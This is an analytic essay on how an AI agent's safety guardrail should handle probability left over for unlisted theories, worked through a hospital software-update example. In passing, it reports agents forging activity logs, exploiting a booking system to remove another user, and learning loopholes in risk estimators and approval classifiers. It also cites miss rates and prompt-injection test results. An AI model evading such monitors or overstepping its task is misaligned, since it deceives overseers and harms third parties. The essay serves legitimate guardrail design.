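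Less of this carries over to the worst-case rule than the paper's title suggests. The theorem assumes that the true world-model is in the set, so r is zero in the guardrail's terms. The "unknown unknowns" are events that nobody has named, not missing models, and the agent has models that predict disaster from them. Cohen and Hutter could make their set large enough for the assumption to be harmless, but they concede that the agent is tractable only with very simple sets. A real guardrail will miss some theories, and setting q to 1 is a rough substitute for the disaster models that the guardrail cannot list.

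The worst-case rule is much cruder than the one Cohen and Hutter's agent follows. Their agent is wary only of unprecedented events, and one safe occurrence of E refutes the disaster model for E, whereas the worst-case rule keeps q at 1 for the thousandth update as well as the first. Their agent also needs the mentor less and less, because its leading models converge on the truth. Bayes' rule cannot reduce r in that way, so a guardrail with r above C would keep referring every action to a person.

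There is also some evidence that heavy pessimism has drawbacks. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 study by Gaskett, who found that planning for the worst possible outcome did more harm than good. Bengio and colleagues tested guardrails in a game with ten possible actions, where too high a reward set off an explosion that ended the game. One guardrail judged each action by the most alarming theory that met a standard of plausibility. When they set that standard very low, the guardrail rejected almost all actions, so the agent rarely blew up but earned very little reward. They list overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor might help.

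### When planning for the worst is reasonable

In decision theory, maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is best. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives an example that shows why few people defend it as a general rule. One option yields 7 or 6, depending on circumstances, and the other yields 15 or 5. Maximin requires choosing the first, even if the second has a 99% chance of yielding 15.

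In *Ethics and Global Climate Change*, Gardiner (2004) defends maximin under conditions from the philosopher John Rawls. Decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities, care little about potential gains, and face unacceptable outcomes. Gardiner uses these conditions to state a core version of the precautionary principle, the idea that uncertainty about a threat is no excuse for failing to guard against it. He argues that climate change meets the conditions because some of its possible effects are catastrophic, the probability of abrupt change is unknown, and stabilising emissions would cost only about 2% of world production. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a later version, which adds that the outcomes must be realistic.

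In a guardrail, the condition about probabilities holds for q but not for r and p, which the worst-case rule treats as known numbers. The rule applies maximin only within the catch-all hypothesis and averages everywhere else. If the guardrail applied maximin to the whole decision, it would refuse the hospital update even with r at zero, because both theories allow some chance of losing records. The designer therefore has to trust the estimate of r while rejecting every estimate of q. This is defensible because r can be measured, but the available methods gave a fourfold range of estimates for the hospital.

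Whether the gains matter little depends on the update, since a new colour scheme can wait but a security fix may be urgent. The economist Jonathan Aldred reads this condition more strongly, to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could make up for them. A hospital that thought this about patient records could not have set C at 0.01, because that means accepting a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing them in return for the benefit. A guardrail with a threshold above zero can therefore use only the weaker reading, that the gains happen to be small.

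Losing the hospital's records is probably unacceptable if there is no other copy, but it may be merely expensive if the hospital makes nightly backups and its staff have practised restoring them.

Realism is the hardest condition to meet. The catch-all hypothesis describes no mechanism, so nobody can assess it by the usual tests of plausibility, such as coherence or analogy with known cases. Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age and the Castle Bravo test make it credible that a list of theories is missing something, but not that the missing thing will delete patient records when this particular update runs. Earlier updates that destroyed data for reasons nobody foresaw would be good evidence, but they would also supply a frequency, which the designer could use for q instead of 1.

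*There is no core to precaution*, a reply to Gardiner, rejects the attempt to capture precaution in a single decision rule and draws instead on a range of precautionary practices in navigation. The hospital could likewise back up the database before the update, or try the update on a copy of the server. Either would protect the records against many faults that nobody has thought of, without requiring a value for q.

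*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* separates two motives for focusing on bad outcomes. Ambiguity aversion means acting as if unknown probabilities were unfavourable. Risk avoidance means giving bad outcomes extra weight even when their probabilities are known. Setting q to 1 expresses ambiguity aversion, but a risk-avoidant designer can get the same decisions by lowering C. If r is 0.005 for every action, the worst-case rule with C = 0.01 approves the same actions as a guardrail that ignores the residual and uses a threshold of about 0.005. A designer whose main concern is that losing records is very bad should lower C and give that reason, rather than claim that unexplained means harmful.

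### Whether unexplained means harmful

That claim is false in some simple cases. Suppose the hospital has two copies of its database and exactly one is corrupt if the catch-all hypothesis is true. An agent might propose deleting copy A or copy B. Only one of these deletions would lose the records, so their harm probabilities under the catch-all must sum to 1. The worst-case rule gives each a probability of 1. This makes sense as the upper end of an interval for each deletion's probability of harm, but not as a belief about both.

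The better argument for a high q is that an agent may learn to get harmful actions past the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues ask how a designer could ensure that the agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. For example, an agent asked to free up disk space may find that the quickest method is to delete old records. If it rewords its request after each refusal until one version passes, that version is likely to be one whose danger the guardrail's theories don't account for. The unexplained cases would then be disproportionately harmful. A reviewer can check whether the agent sees the guardrail's verdicts, in training or in use, and can adapt to them. If it can't, there is much less reason to set q near 1.

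The rule also makes the decision more sensitive to r than any other value of q would, and r is probably the least certain number in the calculation. Raising r by 0.01 raises the hospital update's total by 0.00997, so nearly all of any error in r ends up in the total. This sensitivity discourages teams from looking for gaps, because a team that searches hard and honestly reports r = 0.02 gets a guardrail that refuses everything, while a team that hardly looks can report 0.005 and have a working product.

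### Whether refusing is safe

So far, refusing has counted as harmless. But the hospital update might close a security hole through which attackers could destroy the same records, and there may be dangers in leaving the server alone that nobody has conceived of either. Write p₀ for the probability, according to the represented theories, that the records are lost after a refusal. If the worst-case assumption applies to both options, the total is (1 − r)p + r for approving and (1 − r)p₀ + r for refusing. Approving is then worthwhile when

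(1 − r)(p − p₀) ≤ C.

The separate r has cancelled out. With r = 0.02 and p₀ = 0, the left side is about 0.0025, and the guardrail approves the update that it refused before. All of the rule's extra caution came from exempting refusal from the worst-case assumption. (Measuring harm relative to abstaining makes this comparison explicit.)

Worst-case reasoning can favour inaction even when inaction is plainly dangerous. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Sven Ove Hansson in which a lake seems to be dying and the authorities can add iron acetate or do nothing. Scientists disagree about whether the lake will recover without the iron, recover only with it, or die either way. The death of the lake counts as −12 and the iron's effect on land animals as −5. The worst outcome is therefore −17 if the authorities add iron and −12 if they do nothing. Maximin, which selects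 the option with the least bad worst outcome, favours doing nothing, even though the iron might have saved the lake. Minimax regret instead compares how far each option could fall short of the best choice in hindsight, and selects the one whose largest shortfall is smallest. That shortfall is 5 for adding iron and 7 for doing nothing, so minimax regret favours adding the iron.

The reply to this objection is that many deployments have a tested safe default. If the hospital's server has run on its current version for two years, any unknown danger in leaving it alone for one more night has had hundreds of chances to appear, while an unknown danger in the update has had none. This justifies a lower residual harm rate for refusing than for approving, though not a rate of zero, and this justification weakens as attackers find holes in the old version. Bengio and colleagues (2026) have the guardrail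 withhold its prediction when the risk is too high, which can trigger a safe fallback policy. They say that where abstaining is itself risky, the threshold needs separate analysis and the system needs a conservative default action.

Liaw and Plaut assume that abstaining is safe. This is doubtful in two of their own examples, self-driving cars and surgical robots, since a car that stops in a fast lane is not safe and neither is a robot that stops halfway through an operation. They also prove that if every situation is far from familiar ones, no strategy can guarantee that the average shortfall per step shrinks towards zero. They conclude that the agent should then always abstain, but the proof doesn't fully support this. An agent that never acts might miss a reward of 1 at every step, while an agent that acts once might suffer a loss proportional to the number of steps, so both losses grow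 at the same rate.

Referring the action to a person is often better than refusing it outright. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) recommends a designated supervisor for high-stakes AI. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes an agent that asks for help in unfamiliar situations. This agent performs nearly as well as its mentor and gradually becomes self-sufficient, even when some mistakes are irreparable. It must be able to tell which situations are unfamiliar so that it doesn't ask too often. A worst-case guardrail with r above C doesn't make this distinction, so it would send the hospital's engineer every request, including the one to read the clock. An engineer who gets hundreds of these a day may well start approving them without reading them.

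## Giving the leftover probability a base rate of harm

The base-rate rule replaces certain harm with b, an estimate of how often an action turns out to be harmful when none of the guardrail's theories is true. The guardrail approves when (1 − r)p + rb is at most C. Solving for p gives

p ≤ (C − rb)/(1 − r).

At the hospital's threshold of 0.01, the highest p that the guardrail accepts is:

| Base rate b | r = 0.005 | r = 0.02 | r = 0.5 |
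|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01005 | 0.01018 | 0.0190 |
| 0.01 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 0.1 | 0.0095 | 0.0082 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.0075 | 0 | none |
| 1 | 0.0050 | none | none |

When b equals C, the residual does not affect the decision. When b is below C, the limit rises above C, so a guardrail that reserves probability is more permissive than one that ignores the residual, even if the designer added the reserve as a precaution. The total is a weighted average of p and b, so a low b can bring an estimate slightly above C down below it. For example, an action with p = 0.0101 fails if the guardrail ignores the residual but passes with r = 0.02 and b = 0.001.

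For small r the limit barely rises above C, because it can never exceed C/(1 − r), which is 0.0102 when r is 0.02. With r at 0.5 and b at 0.001, however, the limit nearly doubles, and a guardrail with a very poor list of theories becomes the most lenient. The higher limit is correct if unexplained actions really are that safe, but a designer should have strong evidence for a low b before combining it with a high r. Without such evidence, the designer can cap the limit at C, though the guardrail will then refuse a few actions that the average would allow.

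### How accurate the base rate must be

For a given action, the decision changes at the break-even rate

b* = (C − (1 − r)p)/r.

For the hospital update with r = 0.02, b* is (0.01 − 0.002548)/0.02, or about 0.37. The guardrail should approve unless more than 37 in 100 unexplained updates would lose patient records. A designer unsure whether b is 0.001 or 0.1 doesn't need to choose, because both lead to approval. With r = 0.005, b* is about 1.48, so no possible base rate would lead to refusal. The fourfold disagreement about r determined the decision under the worst-case rule, but it doesn't change the decision here as long as b is below 0.37.

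Other actions need a more accurate b. If p were 0.0095 instead of 0.0026, the break-even rate at r = 0.02 would be only 0.035. Setting b is even harder for very serious harms. If C is one in a million and r is 0.005, even an action with p = 0 has a break-even rate of 0.0002, so the designer would need evidence that fewer than one in 5,000 unexplained cases end in that harm.

### Which past cases to count

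A base rate comes from a reference class, the group of past cases whose frequency of harm the designer uses. The largest available class is all past actions. For example, SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs of its own coding agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, many of them during deliberate tests, and no real conversation reached the highest level. That is less than one alert per 10,000 runs. But a guardrail's theories already explain most routine coding work, so using this frequency for b would assume that the unexplained actions are as safe as the explained ones.

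Past actions of the same type are a closer match. The hospital could count how many earlier updates lost records. The guardrail could explain most of those updates, but the count still limits how often the unexplained ones can have lost records. Suppose 3 in 1,000 updates lost records and the guardrail's theories were inadequate for 2% of all updates. Even if those 2% caused every loss, they lost records only 0.003/0.02 = 15% of the time. This is below the break-even rate of 37%, so the guardrail can approve the new update without separate data on unexplained cases. In general, rb cannot exceed the overall frequency of harm if r matches the share of past cases that were unexplained and future cases resemble past ones.

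Past cases in which the guardrail's explanations failed are the class that matches the definition of q, but this class also has the fewest data. If r is 0.02, the hospital gets one such case for every 50 updates, and somebody still has to discover that the explanations failed. People investigate a surprise that destroys records, but they may never notice one that does no damage.

This biases the estimate upwards. Suppose 10 of 100 unexplained updates lost records. If investigators identify all 10 as unexplained, but only 10 of the 90 harmless ones, the recorded frequency of harm is 0.5 instead of 0.1, which is enough to make the guardrail refuse the hospital update instead of approving it. To correct the bias, the hospital would have to check whether the guardrail's theories had adequately described a random sample of uneventful updates.

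Pooling records would help with the shortage. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, argue that no single organisation or country sees enough failures and near misses to identify every emerging risk, and they call for evidence that others can compare and reuse. To be useful for estimating b, the shared records would need enough detail for each designer to run their own guardrail on them, because different guardrails may list different faults.

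### What a record without harm supports

Setting b to zero isn't justified even if no harm has been observed in the relevant class. Surgeons have the same problem when an operation has not yet gone wrong. For such cases, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a formula often called the rule of three. If an event has not occurred in n cases, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n.

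The formula gives the highest harm rate at which a clean record is still plausible. If the rate is b, the probability of n independent cases without harm is (1 − b)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives b ≈ 3/n for large n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. So 3,000 clean cases support an upper limit of 0.001, but at one unexplained case per 50 updates, collecting them would take 150,000 updates. For its own decision, the hospital needs only seven clean cases to put b below the break-even rate, because if the true rate were 0.37, seven unexplained updates in a row would all be harmless less than 5% of the time.

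The cases have to be independent, and a large number of trials can make them seem so when they aren't. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test in which an outside company tried to hijack coding agents with instructions hidden in the material they read. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models running with Anthropic's approval classifier. The rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.4% on the success rate. But the attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each. If the ten runs of a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the effective number is closer to 72, and the limit is about 4%. Similarly, installing one update on 3,000 identical servers gives much weaker evidence than installing 3,000 different updates.

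Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that a decision should use all the plausible values of a risk, weighted by their probabilities, rather than an upper limit. In their example, a new contrast agent for X-rays had caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's known risk of 0.15%. A prior centred on the old agent's risk gives the next patient a 0.022% chance of a reaction.

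Their argument applies directly to the guardrail, since the total probability of harm depends on q only through its average. If the designer's prior is worth s harms in t imaginary cases, then n real cases without harm give

b = s/(t + n).

A flat prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, has s = 1 and t = 2. After 3,000 clean cases it gives b = 0.00033, a third of the rule-of-three limit. Another common "neutral" prior, with s = 0.5 and t = 1, gives half that, 0.00017. Winkler and colleagues point out that such priors give different estimates when no event has occurred, and they recommend building a prior from real knowledge instead.

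They also show that a cautious estimate can backfire. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the rule-of-three limit for the false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while the average estimate gave 5.3%, so the "conservative" input made the disease look less likely. A guardrail could make a similar mistake if an inflated b led it to refuse a security fix and leave the hospital open to attack. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when someone combines several such limits, as a designer would by multiplying a high r by a high b. A designer who wants a safety margin can still use 3/n, but should add the margin only once.

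### What the developers of approval classifiers publish

Companies that let classifiers approve their coding agents' actions have published error rates, which are tempting to use for b. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports its classifier's results on real and artificial actions, and the company's later announcement adds a study in which a vendor showed paid testers a dangerous command partway through a coding session. Trębacz and colleagues give corresponding figures for Codex. "Overeager" here describes an agent that goes beyond what the user authorised while trying to help.

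| Developer | Cases counted | Event counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real ones | Classifier blocks the action | 0.4% |
| Anthropic | 52 real overeager actions | Classifier approves the action | 17% |
| Anthropic | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Classifier approves the action | 5.7% |
| Anthropic | 1,053 planted dangerous commands | Classifier approves the command | 11% |
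| Trębacz and colleagues | Real requests to act outside the sandbox | Reviewing agent approves the request | 99.1% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Artificial overeager actions | Reviewing agent approves the action | 9.7% |
| Anthropic | Real sessions under the classifier that a safety system had flagged | Session contains serious harm the user had not explicitly requested | 2.4% |

None of these figures is b, the share of unexplained actions that cause harm. Four of them are miss rates, the share of known dangerous actions that were approved. A designer would need to know how common dangerous actions are even to work out what share of approved actions are dangerous. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a classifier with the first two error rates in the table leaves one dangerous action among about 5,900 approvals. If one in 100 is dangerous, the same classifier leaves one among about 580. Neither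 result would be b, because most of the approved actions would be ones that the guardrail could explain.

The misses themselves look more promising, but Anthropic found that in most of those it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, it treated a request to clean up some proposed code changes as permission to overwrite the project's history. Because the classifier had identified the harm, these cases don't belong in the relevant class. The sample of 52 real actions was already small, because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody has to catch and label it. Trębacz and colleagues used artificial cases because OpenAI's internal traffic contains too few dangerous situations.

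The 2.4% figure measures harm only among sessions that a safety system had already found suspicious. The corresponding figure was 6.3% for sessions in which people approved each action. OpenAI ran a replay test whose method is closer to what a designer needs. It reran a small set of situations in which a model had previously pursued misaligned actions, this time with new safeguards, and judged all the actions that the safeguards missed to be of low severity. To estimate b, a developer would have to run this kind of test on a large sample of failed explanations and report how many led to the defined harm.

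### Subjective logic and even division

The base-rate rule is a special case of a formula that the computer scientist Audun Jøsang developed for reasoning with incomplete evidence. Jøsang, in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*, describes an opinion about a statement by its belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which sum to one. A fourth number determines how much of the uncertainty counts in the statement's favour. In a later tutorial, Jøsang (2016), in *Subjective Logic*, calls this number the base rate and writes

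projected probability = belief + base rate × uncertainty.

For the statement that the hospital update will lose records, the belief is (1 − r)p = 0.002548, the disbelief is 0.977452 and the uncertainty is 0.02. The projected probability is (1 − r)p + rb, as in the base-rate rule. Some interval rules have a pessimism weight that enters the sum in the same place as b but has a different meaning. Subjective logic keeps the parts separate, so with b = 0.1 a reviewer can see that 0.002 of the 0.0045 total comes from the base rate and the rest from actual theories.

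The base rate has to come from outside subjective logic. *Base Rates for Belief Functions* (Jøsang, O'Hara and O'Grady, 2010) recommends using statistics for events that repeat, and intuition or analysis for events that happen only once. If nothing else is known, the paper gives each of k possible outcomes a base rate of 1/k. It also shows that this default can be badly wrong when better information exists. If a stranger walks into a clinic and the only possible outcomes are "infected" and "not infected", the default gives a 50% chance of infection, although most diseases are far rarer.

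Philippe Smets's pignistic probability uses even division. In *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model*, Smets (2000) separates the beliefs a person holds from the probabilities they need to make a decision. When evidence doesn't distinguish between several outcomes, its weight stays with the whole group until a decision is due and is then divided equally among them. Jøsang's original formula is equivalent to this rule.

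The result for the same update depends on how the designer describes the outcomes. If the outcomes are "records lost" and "records kept", the residual harm rate is 1/2, the hospital update's total is 0.0125, and the guardrail refuses. If the designer divides the second outcome into "records kept, no restart needed" and "records kept, restart needed", the rate drops to 1/3, the total drops to 0.0092, and the guardrail approves. Dividing "records lost" into deletion and corruption instead would raise the rate to 2/3.

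Smets knew about this and gave his own example. A guard at a power plant sees two unfamiliar alarms. According to the manual, the first concerns a circuit with two possible states and the second a circuit with three, so the guard gives the first circuit's first state a probability of 1/2 and the second circuit's first state a probability of 1/3. The guard then reads on the next page that these two states always occur together. Smets accepts the unequal probabilities because the guard's actual belief in each state is zero and only the betting probabilities differ. His rule for choosing the outcomes is to group any that must always carry the same stakes.

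Even division gives the guardrail a definite answer, but one that depends on how the outcomes are counted. If the hospital cares only whether it keeps its records, there are two outcomes and the rate is 1/2. If it later counts a long restart as a separate outcome, the probability of losing records falls to 1/3, although nobody has learned anything about the update. Even division is therefore a poor default for b. It also produces many refusals, since with r at 0.02 a rate of 1/2 makes only actions with p = 0 acceptable.

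Smets also allows some belief to fall outside the listed outcomes, and his formula removes this share by rescaling the rest. A designer who put the residual there would get p back, as if there were no residual. The residual belongs to harm and no harm jointly, because one of them must occur even if every theory on the list is false.

### Whether unexplained cases resemble past ones

All these estimates assume that the next unexplained action resembles earlier ones. A first-of-its-kind risk, such as the particle collider that Ord and colleagues examined, may have no earlier cases. Software updates have many, but the mix of unexplained cases changes over time. When better searching adds theories to the guardrail's list, the cases that remain unexplained are those whose explanations are harder to find, and they may be more or less dangerous than the earlier ones.

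A designer can check whether b has changed by estimating it from older cases and comparing it with the harm rate in newer ones, but small samples make this a weak test. If b doubled from 0.05 to 0.10 between two batches of 40 unexplained cases, the expected number of harms would rise only from two to four, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

A more serious objection is that an agent doesn't propose actions at random. Trębacz and colleagues note that training an agent to complete tasks creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. Lu and Bengio describe a user who asked an agent to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, so it removed the person at the front of the queue. It could not undo this when the user objected. A base rate from ordinary bookings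 would be of very little use for estimating the probability of harm from an action like that.

Such selection can greatly increase the harm rate. Suppose one in 100 unexplained actions is harmful, but harmful ones are 20 times as likely to complete the task because they bypass safeguards. If the agent proposes only actions that work, the harm rate among its proposals is 0.01 × 20/(0.01 × 20 + 0.99), or about 17%. The hospital's guardrail should still approve at this rate, but would have to start refusing if harmful actions were about 59 times as likely to work.

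A designer can allow for selection by estimating b from actions that the agent proposed, since their harm rate already reflects the agent's preferences. The sample has to include refused proposals, or the estimate will cover only actions that the guardrail allowed. The designer could run the refused actions on a copy of the server to see what would have happened. The agent must also have had the same opportunities to adapt as it will have in use. Anthropic's classifier, for instance, doesn't see the agent's justifications, and a person takes over after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. A base rate measured under those limits might be too low for a system that lets the agent keep trying.

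Each new version of the agent needs a new estimate of b, based on trustworthy records. Lu and Bengio report that in a 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents developed ways to make an activity log show one command when they had run another, and about 7% of the agents that investigators examined had tested the method on a small scale. If an agent can do this, some of the cases recorded as harmless may not have been, and the designer should not use that record to lower b.

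## Widening the harm estimate into an interval

Estimating a base rate requires records of unexplained actions, and a new product may not have any. The interval rule needs only the values of q that are consistent with the evidence. But the resulting range of harm probabilities doesn't determine whether to approve the action, so the designer also needs a rule for making that decision from the range.

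### What a credal set contains

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates the idea with an urn of 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing red is 1/3, but the probability of drawing blue could be anything from 0 to 2/3. A reasoner who doesn't want to pick a number for blue can keep a credal set, which here is a set of probability distributions with one for each possible mixture.

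The encyclopedia compares it to a committee in which each member holds one distribution. Unlike the theories in a guardrail's list, the members have no weights, so their distributions can't be averaged by weight. When new evidence arrives, each member updates separately by Bayes' rule.

Many people prefer betting on red to betting on blue, but prefer betting on "blue or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". No single distribution justifies both preferences, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the opposite. Both make sense to someone who judges each bet by its least favourable distribution. The lowest probability of winning is 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, and it is 2/3 for "blue or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow".

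A credal set also contains more information than the ranges it produces. The probabilities of blue and yellow each range from 0 to 2/3, but they add up to 2/3 in every distribution in the set. A reasoner who kept only the two ranges would lose this constraint.

### Keeping the known part and freeing the rest

The credal set that suits a guardrail comes from robust statistics, where Peter Huber used it to describe data that might be partly corrupt. Martin (2022), in *Details from the Week 03a example*, writes this contamination model as all distributions of the form

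(1 − ε)P₀ + εQ,

where P₀ is a given distribution and Q can be any distribution at all. For a guardrail, P₀ is the prediction of the represented theories, ε is the residual r, and Q is whatever the missing explanations would predict. Wenmackers and Romeijn also described the catch-all by a set of probability assignments, but they left its total weight open. Peter Walley, who developed much of the theory of imprecise probability, called the same model a linear-vacuous mixture, "vacuous" meaning that Q carries no information.

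Because Q can give harm any probability from 0 to 1, the total harm probability P lies in the range

(1 − r)p ≤ P ≤ (1 − r)p + r.

The width of the interval always equals the residual, r. In an example from *Linear Vacuous Mixtures*, a documentation page for the Python library improb, an outcome with probability 0.2 and a residual of 0.1 gets a lower limit of 0.18. Adding the residual to that lower limit gives an upper limit of 0.28.

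Martin's note shows that a distribution fits the model exactly when every event keeps at least 1 − r times its original probability. Subtracting (1 − r)P₀ from such a distribution leaves a nonnegative remainder that totals r, and dividing this remainder by r gives Q. A reviewer can therefore conclude that r is too small if missing theories could reduce the probability of any event by more than a fraction r.

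For the hospital update, r = 0.02 gives a range from 0.0025 to 0.0225, with the threshold of 0.01 inside it. With r = 0.005 the range is 0.0026 to 0.0076, all of it below the threshold. A designer who can't decide between the two residuals can use the larger one, because its credal set contains every distribution in the smaller one's. (Margins for computational error, such as those in *The Scientist AI*, would widen the range further.)

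### Rules for deciding from a range

With a benefit of 1 and a loss of 100, approving the update has an expected value of 1 − 100P, and refusing has a value of 0. When r = 0.02, the expected value of approving ranges from −1.25 to 0.75 across the credal set, so approving is better than refusing under some probabilities in the set and worse under others.

Gamma-maximin compares the options by their lowest expected value over the set, which statisticians label gamma, and picks the option for which this value is highest. Approving scores −1.25 and refusing scores 0, so the guardrail refuses. Approving has its lowest value when q is 1, which makes this rule identical to the worst-case rule.

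The Hurwicz rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, takes a weighted average of the two ends. If the upper end gets a pessimism weight a, the average is

(1 − a)(1 − r)p + a[(1 − r)p + r] = (1 − r)p + ra.

This is the base-rate formula with *a* in place of *b*, so the break-even value for the update is again 0.37. But *a* expresses the designer's attitude to not knowing the frequency that *b* estimates. If half of the next 40 unexplained updates lost records, the designer would have to abandon a base rate of 0.1, but could keep a pessimism weight of 0.1 and apply it to a narrower range of *q*.

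E-admissibility keeps every option that is best under at least one member of the set. Approving the update is best if q is 0.1 and refusing is best if q is 0.9, so the rule permits both and leaves the choice to some further test. A guardrail can approve or refuse on its own only when the same option is best under every member, and refer all other cases to a person.

| Rule | Harm probability compared with C = 0.01 | Verdict on the update, r = 0.02 |
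|---|---|---|
| Gamma-maximin | 0.0225 | refuse |
| Hurwicz, a = 0.1 | 0.0045 | approve |
| Hurwicz, a = 0.5 | 0.0125 | refuse |
| E-admissibility | every value in the range | either is permitted |
| Approve, refuse or refer | both ends of the range | refer |

Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares rules of this kind on six bets about a coin whose probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.7. Gamma-maximin selects a bet that pays 2.35 whichever way the coin lands. E-admissibility rejects this bet because at every probability in the range, some other bet has a higher expected value. Gamma-maximin can therefore choose an option that no member of the committee thinks best. This can happen only when there is a third option besides approving and refusing.

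Troffaes also observes that E-admissibility leaves fewer options as beliefs become more definite, whereas Gamma-maximin usually returns a single option even under complete ignorance. A refusal under Gamma-maximin therefore looks the same whether the theories predict harm or give no information about it, so a guardrail's log should record the range as well as the verdict.

### The referral band

The guardrail approves automatically when the upper end of the range is at most C, and refuses automatically when the lower end is above C. Solving each condition for p gives a band in which it refers the action to a person:

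(C − r)/(1 − r) < p ≤ C/(1 − r).

The band is r/(1 − r) wide, or slightly more than r. With r = 0.005, the guardrail approves up to p = 0.0050, refers up to 0.01005 and refuses above that. It automatically approves the hospital update, at 0.0026. With r = 0.02, the lower limit is negative, so the guardrail approves nothing and refers everything up to 0.0102. Nearly all of the band lies below C because the residual can raise a small harm probability much more than it can lower it.

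Referral takes time, and it helps only if the person can find information the guardrail lacks. Suppose an engineer's check takes time worth half the update's benefit and always catches a dangerous update. Referring is then worth (1 − P) − 0.5, or about 0.48 at the upper end of the range. This is better than the worst case for approving or refusing, so under Gamma-maximin the guardrail refers the update instead of refusing it. But if the engineer catches only half of dangerous updates, referral's worst case falls to about −0.64 and the guardrail refuses again. An engineer who knows only the theories the guardrail has may catch no more than half.

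### Narrowing the range of q

Evidence about unexplained actions can narrow q to a range from q₁ to q₂ without fixing its value. The total then lies between (1 − r)p + rq₁ and (1 − r)p + rq₂, and the referral band becomes

(C − rq₂)/(1 − r) < p ≤ (C − rq₁)/(1 − r).

The effect can be large. The hospital's records of earlier updates, for example, showed that the unexplained ones could have lost data at most 15% of the time. With r = 0.02, different ranges of q give these results:

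| Range of q | Harm probability of the update | Approve up to p = | Refuse above p = | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.0025 to 0.0225 | none | 0.0102 | refer |
| 0 to 0.15 | 0.0025 to 0.0055 | 0.0071 | 0.0102 | approve |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.0045 to 0.0105 | 0.0020 | 0.0082 | refer |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.0125 to 0.0225 | none | 0 | refuse |

The last row might apply to an agent that had learned to exploit gaps in the guardrail's theories. The second row is more encouraging. The guardrail can approve an action only if q₂ is at most C/r, which is 0.5 here, and a designer can often defend a limit like that without enough data for a precise base rate. The limit only has to hold for the kind of action in question, but the earlier warnings about changing agents and missing records apply to it as much as to b.

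### Elga's two bets

Some philosophers think ranges of probability lead to irrational choices. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines two bets on whether it will rain, offered one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5.

Anyone with a single probability of rain will take at least one of the bets, because A is favourable below 60% and B is favourable above 40%. If the probability is only known to lie between 10% and 80%, the expected value of A runs from −$5 to $12.50, and that of B from −$7.50 to $10. E-admissibility then allows a person to refuse each bet when it comes up, and so to end with nothing instead of a certain $5. (This resembles the arguments in which a bettor is certain to lose money, but here the person only misses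 a gain.) Elga concludes that perfectly rational agents have precise probabilities.

One reply is that a person who follows Gamma-maximin can look ahead. Once they have taken A, they will also take B, since that replaces a possible loss with a certain $5. Foreseeing this, they take A. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, lists his original remark about a rule of this type as an error. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, argues that Elga has not established his claim. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also defend imprecise probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think it legitimate for a rule merely to permit refusing both bets.

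Guardrails usually assess one action at a time, and Elga's problem arises in that setting. Suppose an agent proposes a change to the hospital's patient database and then another to its billing database. Each change has a benefit of 1, and destroying either database is a loss of 100. The represented theories give both changes a harm probability of 0, r is 0.015, and if the catch-all hypothesis is true, exactly one of the changes destroys its database. Each change then has a harm probability between 0 and 0.015, so Gamma-maximin rejects each on its own. But approving both has a benefit of 2 and an expected loss of 1.5, whichever database is in danger, so it has a higher expected value than refusing both under every member of the credal set.

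The example depends on knowing that only one database can be lost. If both could be lost, the expected loss might be as high as 3, and refusing both actions would again be best for some members. The objection therefore applies much less to a guardrail with no information about how unknown harms are connected. A designer who has such information should let the guardrail assess related actions together.

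No real guardrail is perfectly rational, and Elga also concedes in a footnote that his argument does not count against rules meant to guide agents who are not perfectly rational.

His objection to the "midpoint rule" is more relevant to a designer considering Hurwicz. He argues that if the evidence doesn't support a precise probability, it would be strange for it to support the precise betting odds that come from using the middle of the range. A pessimism weight of 0.37 instead of 0.38 can change the verdict on the hospital update, and no evidence about updates favours either weight, so the designer has to defend the weight as a policy.

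### When learning widens the range

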